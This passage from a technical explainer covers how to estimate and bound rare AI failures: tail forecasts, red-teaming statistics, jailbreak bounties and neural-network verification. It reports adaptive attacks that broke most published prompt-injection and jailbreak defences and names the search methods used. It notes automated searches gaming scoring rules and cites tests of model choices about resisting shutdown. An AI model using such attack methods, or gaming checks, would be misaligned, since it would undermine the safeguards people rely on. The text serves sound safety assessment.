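For example, suppose the one-in-100 input has p = 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 input has p = 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a line through these two points rises by 0.405 for each tenfold increase in rarity. Extending the line by three more tenfold steps gives the one-in-a-million input a score of −1.00, or a probability of about 6.5%.

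A quicker way to do this calculation is to multiply the exponent of p by the same factor at each tenfold step, which works because ψ follows a straight line. Here the exponent goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, and then to −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19. The last gives p = 10^(−1.19), or 6.5%.

The forecast is sensitive to the second measurement.

| Measured p of the one-in-1,000 input | Predicted p of the one-in-a-million input |
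|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.13% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.5% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 14% |
| 10⁻³ | 42% |

The line also implies a failure rate, which is the average of the elicitation probabilities. With the original figures, it is about 1.3 in a million. About nine tenths of that comes from inputs rarer than one in 1,000, and a sample of 1,000 would include few, if any, of them. Halving or doubling the second measurement moves the implied rate to about 0.6 or 3 in a million, so a twofold error can change whether the agent appears to meet a target of one in a million.

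Some of this uncertainty would remain even with perfect measurements of p, because the highest-scoring of 1,000 random inputs is seldom exactly the one-in-1,000 input. In nine samples out of ten, its true rarity is between one in 330 and one in 19,500. Using ten points instead of two averages out part of this noise.

### Accuracy on up to 90,000 queries

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A variant of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tuned only to be helpful, wrote 100,000 queries about each substance to draw out harmful information. The researchers then computed the probability that each of four models would answer a query with one particular harmful sentence. They fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared its forecast with the actual highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

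The tail-line forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the tail line and 2.4 for the bell curve. If the tail line's accuracy rate and average error describe the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than one order of magnitude were off by at least 3.5 on average. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

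The probability of one fixed sentence is only a proxy for harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, the worst deployment query produced the key term in more than half of its answers, although no evaluation query did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases. But 100 samples are too few to measure an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, so measuring near misses as unlikely as those in the worked example requires direct calculation or importance sampling.

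Another experiment was closer to the accidental failures of a plant agent. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the undesirable choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. On questions where no evaluation prompt had made that choice the more likely one, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so their method had a smaller advantage where a developer would most need a forecast.

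In all these experiments, Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. They did not test what happens when the sources differ.

Angell and colleagues made a more modest kind of prediction without fitting a tail. They estimated elicitation probabilities for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, and let F(τ) be the fraction at or below a threshold τ. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is then

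1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

This predicted the results on the other 70% well. But if no evaluation request exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any n. The formula can therefore estimate how often observed levels of risk will recur, but estimating how often higher levels will occur requires an assumption about the tail.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out why the tail line goes wrong. They split the difference between the forecast and the actual highest score as follows:

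forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing types + remainder.

The noise arises because step 3 assigns each of the top ten scores a fixed rarity, but each score's true rarity is random. Apart from a scale factor, the noise has the same distribution for every model. On average, it raises the forecast. For example, if there are ten scores, the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected highest score in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. Using different fractions in step 3 can remove this bias, but not the random scatter.

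Curvature makes the forecast too low if scores rise faster with rarity than the line does, and too high if they level off.

The last named term covers rare types of input that the evaluation set happens to lack. If a type makes up a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it is absent from m evaluation inputs but present among n deployment inputs is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

In the example plant, ε is 10⁻⁵ for maintenance notes with obsolete pressure units. With 1,000 evaluation inputs and a fleet that receives a million commands a day, the formula gives 99%. The assessor would almost certainly fit the line without any such note in the evaluation set, and the fleet would receive about ten of them on its first day.

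Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of the eleven open models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. With 44 evaluation prompts, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

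These figures are worst cases from very small evaluation sets, so they do not contradict the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported. The prompts may also explain part of the difference. One model, given a single instruction, wrote all the queries about a given substance, whereas real users write about many subjects in many styles, so a small sample of their queries is more likely to miss a rare type. A plant's inputs are probably more like real users' queries in this respect.

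### Training a model to have a predictable tail

No forecaster can predict a type of failure if the common inputs show no sign of it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model during training. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Training could also reduce this error by making the model riskier on the evaluation inputs, which would raise a forecast that was too low. To discourage this, their main method ignores upward adjustments to scores.

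They built two settings in which a rare, risky type of input was usually missing from the evaluation set. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against it. Training with their method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which made the forecasts about eight times more accurate. Training the model simply to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the second setting, an agent crossed a grid that occasionally contained many traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, which made the forecasts about four times more accurate, but ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15.

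The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. An earlier attempt on such prompts had made the models reply mostly in asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count its improved forecasts as evidence.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy, because the model may learn to fail in ways the score does not measure. The password score depended only on the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the sentence. The researchers checked for this in a version of the game with stricter instructions. In 8,064 longer replies, the untrained model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did. An assessor would need a similar check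 for every new score. The method also requires training on sets of scored inputs as large as those seen in deployment, so it saves effort only for an owner who will later make many forecasts from small samples.

### Why a forecast is not a certificate

The tail line has no known error rate, unlike a certificate. It gives a single best guess, and Jones and colleagues leave estimating its uncertainty to later work. An assessor could calculate a margin of error for the line, but that margin would hold only if the tail stayed straight and the sample included every type of input that matters.

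Measuring near misses weakens the earlier proof of the label bound. The bad system in that proof has the same small chance of failing on every input, so an assessor who can measure elicitation probabilities would recognise it from the first input. But if a system always fails on one input in a million and never fails on the rest, a sample that misses the bad inputs has the same scores as a perfect system's. Without an assumption about the tail, the assessor still needs about three million inputs.

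The distance of the extrapolation also matters. The published tests cover deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. The plant's fleet would issue 3.65 × 10¹¹ commands in a thousand years. A forecast from 1,000 inputs would therefore have to extend the line by more than eight orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether a tail stays straight that far.

A forecast is more useful as a warning. If the line predicts that one of tomorrow's million inputs will have a 6.5% chance of causing an accident, the owner has good reason to investigate before anything goes wrong. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a system is in use. For the fleet, this would provide a million scores a day, so the forecast would require less extrapolation and the owner could spot a rising trend without waiting for an accident.

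### Attackers outside the sample

The forecast applies directly to an attacker who can only pick from random draws, because the best of k draws is the worst query in a deployment of size k. In the worked example, a contractor with 1,000 genuine maintenance notes could expect the best one to work about once in 10,000 attempts. With a million notes, the best would work 6.5% of the time, and submitting it ten times would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. The density-ratio formula gave no limit for a million draws. The forecast does give an estimate, but it is only as reliable as the straight line it is based on.

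The line describes only the sampled distribution, and an attacker who searches for failures does not draw from that distribution. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum took the evaluation prompts from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, or from a typical error of about 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 3.7. Training on the same mismatch restored the accuracy, but it required samples of the deployment prompts, which a defender rarely has for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

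They also proved that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence does not limit the forecast's error, just as it did little to limit the failure rate. Two distributions can have an arbitrarily small divergence and still have one-in-n scores that differ by any chosen amount, once n is large enough. Their construction draws only two inputs in every n from the riskier source.

Forecasts can still help a defender plan a search for attacks. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of settings, and in 79% of those where the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

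## Searching for failures by red-teaming

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. Attackers search for such inputs, so an assessor has to do the same to find out what attackers could achieve. Testers can learn from every attempt and focus on the areas where the system seems weakest.

### What finding and not finding establish

One confirmed red-team success proves that the failure set is not empty. Suppose a tester writes a maintenance note that leads the agent in the example plant to propose a dangerous pressure, and the gate accepts the command. This result shows that such notes exist, without a large sample or any assumption about future inputs, but it does not show how often they would turn up in normal operation.

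A red-teaming search that finds no failures shows only that one team, with its particular access and budget, did not find any. Random sampling rarely finds the worst input, but it can bound a failure rate because the chance of missing every failure can be calculated for any given rate. The chance that a red-teaming search misses a failure depends on what the testers think to try, and cannot be calculated.

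Let d be the probability that the search would find a failure if one exists. By Bayes' theorem, an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that a failure exists by 1 − d. An assessor who began with even odds would then put the probability of a failure at 9% if d is 90%, but at 47% if d is 10%. The search result is the same in both cases, so the assessor needs separate evidence about d.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

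Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used fixed lists of known attacks or general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, chosen and tuned for each defence.

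They searched for attacks in four ways. The first used gradients to find the changes to a text that would help the attack most. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth relied on people looking for attacks themselves. All four repeat a loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the best attempts.

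| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

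The evolutionary search succeeded far more often than fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a standard set of attacks, while the search reached 96%. None of those fixed attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. With various defences added, its success rate ranged from 47% to 81%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the participants, because many of them tried each scenario while the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded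 in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### How to read a reported attack rate

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the system, and it can change a great deal with what the researchers count. In one challenge against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the MELON defense cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That reduction is valuable if an attacker gets only one try. An attacker who can keep sending submissions of the same quality would succeed after about 250 attempts on average, and a skilled attacker would need fewer.

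Success rates per submission also depend on who takes part. In another challenge, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. The difference probably reflects who attempted each version and how they attacked it, since the filter is unlikely to have helped them.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts. A low rate under a determined adaptive search is better evidence, but only for attackers with similar skill, access and resources.

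Some defences may still be more useful than others. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. An attack that takes an expert several weeks is out of reach for most people. The researchers also consider filters worth using against unsophisticated attackers. They left out systems that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against such systems in most of the chosen scenarios.

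Work in 2026 has found both new failures and some defences that held. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined a jailbreak detector with a reported attack success rate of 0% on the model Llama-3-8B. The detector's developers had tested it against attacks modified to evade it, but Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then built a replacement that limited their best attack to a 7% success rate, with 13 times as much computation, even though the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. This result is encouraging, but Derya and Sunar designed both the defence and the attack on it, and the first detector had passed a similar test.

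*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive program to try to extract secrets from models in nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check on the model's responses in ordinary application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been a random sample of all future attacks, the rule of three would limit the success rate to one in 5,000. They were not a random sample, so the result shows how many attacks were tried but doesn't limit the success rate of future ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a more general reason for confidence, which is that the defences that survive tend to use properties an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

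### Bounties and government tests of deployed safeguards

The best public evidence on protection against catastrophic misuse concerns universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the classifiers with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

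*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four versions of a guarded model. Participants tried to make the model answer eight questions, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. An answer qualified if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a list of criteria. An attack was a high-risk flaw if it got the model to give qualifying answers to more than five questions, and universal if it did so for all eight.

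| Version | Queries | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Finding no failures can be weak evidence that none exist. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but expert testers outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

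The production version had the lowest rate of flaws per query, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The counts are too small to show that it was stronger than the two-stage version. If the two were equally vulnerable, and their six combined flaws fell at random among the queries, the production version would have one or none about half the time. The same calculation with the oldest version gives 15%. The rewards and half of the questions also changed between campaigns.

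The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined, though some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of work with most of the leading laboratories, Davies attributes such gains to targeted investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are.

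The non-profit FAR.AI ran a cheaper test on more companies' models in June and July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the tester's attacks were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the tester's were. No attack was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

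Randomly sampling attacks puts an upper bound on the share that succeed, but only within the collection sampled. If 1,000 draws produce no successes, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. With more than 100 million combinations, about 300,000 could work on Claude Fable 5 without contradicting the result. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 at more than $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5, and says that this is "not a certificate of safety".

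Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Those attacks may matter most for well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, including almost all that used fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

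### Rules to fix before the search

An assessor can make a search more informative by writing down beforehand what counts as a failure, what access the testers have, how much they may spend and when they will stop.

For the example plant, a failure might be a command that the gate accepts and takes the simulated column above its pressure limit within thirty minutes. An engineer should confirm each failure the search reports, because automated searches can learn to exploit the scoring rule. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

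Missed successes also affect which attacks count as universal jailbreaks. The automated grader that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labellers recognised, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If these errors fell evenly across requests, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the grader to record a 75% success rate. The test for a universal jailbreak may therefore have been much stricter than its stated threshold.

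Access can range from seeing only the system's outputs to having its weights. Knowing the defence raised the search's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) specifies that the attacker can change a pop-up and the web pages it controls, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence, and has up to ten rounds of queries. In the plant, the equivalent might be a contractor who can write maintenance notes and see the resulting commands, but cannot alter the sensors.

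The budget should cover hours, queries and money, since better rewards attract more and better testers. The security company Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in a public contest to attack AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A stopping rule prevents a vendor from ending a search just as the testers are making progress. Applying the results to real attackers assumes that they will have no more access, skill or resources than the testers, and no easier goal.

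### Planting known flaws

The assessor can estimate the detection probability d by hiding flaws for the testers to find. Engineers could train copies of the plant agent to mishandle certain phrases, or restore weaknesses they had already repaired. The testers would not know which copies contained a hidden flaw, and none of those copies would go into service.

If the testers find k of m planted flaws, the estimate of the detection rate d is k/m. If they find 15 of 20, the estimate is 75%, but with so few flaws the true rate could be as low as 54% at 95% confidence. Even if they find all 20, it could be as low as 86%. To show that they miss fewer than 1% of such flaws, they would have to find all of 299 planted flaws. Certifying a 1% failure rate takes the same number of clean labels, because the calculation is the same.

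Planted flaws can also help estimate how many genuine ones remain. If the testers find s genuine flaws, and find genuine and planted flaws at the same rate, the total number of genuine flaws is about

s × m/k.

If testers find six genuine flaws and 15 of the 20 planted ones, the estimated total is eight genuine flaws, so about two remain undiscovered. If they find no genuine flaws, the formula gives an estimate of zero, even if they missed most of the planted ones. In that case, the assessor should report the detection rate, which is the share of planted flaws found.

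Both estimates assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. This is doubtful, because engineers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can imagine. Planting flaws of varying difficulty and reporting a detection rate for each kind makes the assumption easier to judge. A backdoor that needs a digital signature would have a detection rate of practically zero, however well the testers did on the other flaws.

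The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran was a natural version of this test. People broke all 29 scenarios, so each had a known flaw, and the evolutionary search detected 69% of them. An assessor who relied on the search would have reported no failure in the other nine, although each had one.

Red-teaming detects a flaw only if testers produce an input that triggers it and a grader recognises the failure, so the two probabilities multiply. If testers produce such an input 75% of the time and the grader recognises 76.4% of failures, the combined detection rate is about 57%. This assumes that the grader gets one chance to recognise each flaw and is no worse at recognising the failures that are hardest to find.

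### Measuring effort to the first success

The time it takes to find a first failure shows how much protection a defence adds, even if the failure was always likely to exist. However, the time reported by successful testers leaves out the hours spent by those who failed. The person who found the high-risk flaw in Anthropic's production classifiers took 30 hours, while all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. An assessor should report both figures.

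An unsuccessful search can still give a lower limit on the effort needed to succeed. Suppose every hour of work has the same small chance of success. After H hours without a success, the rule of three puts that chance at no more than 3/H with 95% confidence, so the average effort needed is at least H/3. For a universal jailbreak of the production classifiers, this lower limit is about 580 hours, which a group of ten could put in by working 58 hours each.

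The number of hours spent red-teaming is often uncertain. For an earlier bounty, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that the estimate might be too high because it relied on participants' own reports.

The lower limit also assumes that future attackers will have no more skill and no better tools than the testers. This assumption can be wrong, as when experts broke the two-stage classifier after the bounty participants had failed. It no longer holds once somebody publishes an attack, because others can reuse it with little effort. For example, the 10-minute success in AISI's comparison used a publicly known vulnerability.

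### Estimating the failure types not yet found

When a search produces many successes, the assessor can use the repetitions to judge how much is left to find. Suppose testers find 40 maintenance notes that cause dangerous commands in the plant and sort them into 12 types. Six types contain only one note. The chance that the next success will be of a new type is then about

6/40 = 15%.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It works because, if the order of the successes is random, each of the 40 notes is equally likely to have come last. The last note's type was new only if no other note shares it, which is true of six of the 40.

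A related formula gives a rough minimum for the number of types not yet found. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the expected numbers of types that turn up zero times, once and twice. If type i appears at random with an average count of λᵢ, these are

f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), f₁ = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and f₂ = Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂).

If three of the plant's types appeared exactly twice, at least about 36/6 = 6 types remain unseen.

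These estimates assume that the successes are independent, that the search method stays the same and that attackers will search in the same way. Testers who copy each other's ideas produce too many repeats, which makes the search look more complete than it is. The assessor should set the rule for sorting failures into types in advance, because splitting them more finely creates more types with a single member. If there are no successes, the method gives no estimate.

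The method also doesn't count types that the testers would never try. Timm and colleagues found that random and expert-chosen attacks exposed much the same weaknesses, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten combinations of model and domain. But both sets of attacks combined the same 67 techniques, so neither could reveal a weakness that only some other technique would expose.

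### Searching again after each repair

A repair changes the system, so hours spent testing the old version no longer count in full towards the new one. The testers should first repeat the attack that worked, then try new variants written by someone who knows what the engineers changed, and then repeat the wider search. A repair that blocks only the original wording would pass the first check. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact versions.

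Repairs can also leave other weaknesses unfixed. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they produced a similar number or more against Grok 4.5 than against Grok 4.3. An assessor who retested only the biological attacks would have judged the repairs a complete success.

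The testers should keep some attacks secret from the engineers, because a repair that stops the attacks it was fitted to provides little evidence that it will stop new ones. Even then, a clean retest is informative only to the extent that the secret attacks resemble what real attackers will try next. The retest should also cover the whole deployed system, not just the repaired model, because Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked.

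## Proving that no input in a set causes failure

Even if a red team finds no failures, a better attacker may still find one. A worst-case guarantee rules this out for a specified set of inputs, S, by proving that no input in S causes the failure. The proof does not depend on how often each input occurs or on who chose it.

### From "rare" to "absent"

A certificate limits an average over the distribution D of accepted inputs:

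Σ D(x) e(x) ≤ p,

where e(x) is the elicitation probability. A worst-case guarantee is a claim about each input separately:

e(x) = 0 for every x in S.

If e(x) = 0 for every input x in S, an attacker who can only choose inputs from S cannot cause a failure. The failure rate Σ Q(x) e(x) is zero for any distribution Q over S, however large the density ratio between Q and D.

If S is small, an engineer can test every member. Suppose the example plant replaces free-text maintenance notes with a form that has four menus of ten options each, so only 10,000 notes are possible. If the sensor readings are fixed and the agent has no randomness, finding that all 10,000 resulting commands are safe proves that no note causes a failure with those readings.

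Testing every input is impossible for free text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs may have to try every one. A proof over a large set S therefore has to use the network's internal structure to reason about many inputs at once.

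### Bound propagation by hand

The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number inside the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂.

Neurons of this kind, called ReLUs, turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Let x be a scaled temperature reading that an attacker can set anywhere from 0 to 3, and let y be the network's output, the pressure increase to apply, in bar.

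1. Since x lies between 0 and 3, so does h₁.
2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 2, h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. The output y is therefore at most 3 − 0 = 3 and at least 0 − 2 = −2.

If the column can tolerate an increase of 4 bar, the proof is complete and covers infinitely many readings. If it can tolerate only 2 bar, the proof fails because the upper bound is 3, even though the network is safe, since y rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The bound is too high because step 3 combined h₁ = 3, which requires x = 3, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 1. Intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same reading. In a deep network, the bounds can become looser with each layer.

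Splitting the range is one remedy. If the engineer repeats the calculation for readings from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, the upper bounds are 1, 2 and 2, which proves the 2-bar limit. Another is to keep the bounds as formulas in x. On this range h₁ equals x, and h₂ is never below x − 1, so

y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1,

which is the exact maximum. The line x − 1 was a good choice. Any line a(x − 1) with a between 0 and 1 also lies on or below h₂, but it gives the bound y ≤ 3 − 2a, which is useless for small a. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are still too loose. Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a good compromise between speed and precision. A zonotope is a geometric shape that keeps track of which values vary together.

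Splitting can require a lot of computation. Every ReLU whose input might be positive or negative creates two cases, so 300 of them create up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that any property they prove is true, but they sometimes fail to prove a true property.

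### What current verifiers can prove

The best evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a set S, a property and a time limit. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It solved 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on six groups of problems.

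| Task | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Filtering of sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
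| Image classification, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound. The easy transformer problems had also been removed. Even so, the vision transformers were tiny and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Each proof covered changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

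Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then be less accurate. One CIFAR-10 image classifier in the competition was correct on 83.5% of images, and was proven to stay correct on 66.0% under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A classifier with the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was correct on 57.2% and proven to stay correct under those larger changes on 35.5%.

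Verifiers can also contain errors. The organisers count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The proposers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. On other problems, the organisers recorded ten ACT results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, while computers run them with limited precision.

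An assessor can reduce the risk of mistakes in the verifier by having a second program check its proof. *TorchLean* (2026) implements interval and CROWN bounds in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, together with programs that check certificates. Checking the proof does not guard against a badly chosen set S or property.

### Randomized smoothing and its radius

Randomized smoothing, which robust conformal prediction also uses, gives a proof without analysing the network's interior. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on every noisy copy and uses the most common answer.

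1. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x produces the most common answer. Suppose p is above one half.
2. An attacker moves x by a distance d. Noisy copies that lie further in the direction of the move become more likely, and those behind become less likely.
3. The worst network for the defender is therefore one that gives the common answer only on the side the attacker is moving away from. For that region to have probability p, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of the move. Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
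4. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − d ahead, so the probability of the common answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).
5. This stays above one half as long as d is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. No input within that distance of x can change the majority answer, whatever the network's size or design. If the plant's engineers add noise of half a degree to a temperature reading and 99% of noisy copies give the same command, R is about 1.16 degrees.

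However, the defender has to estimate p from a finite number of runs, so the limits of sampling apply here too. If all n runs agree, the lower confidence bound on p is α^(1/n), by the same calculation as in the zero-failure test. With 100,000 runs in agreement and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

| Unanimous votes | Largest radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
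| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 10 million | 4.8σ |
| 7 billion | 6σ |

These votes are easier to collect than labels, because a computer can check whether two answers agree without anyone judging whether they are safe. Because no one judges safety, the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the agent's usual command for x is dangerous, it remains the usual command throughout the ball.

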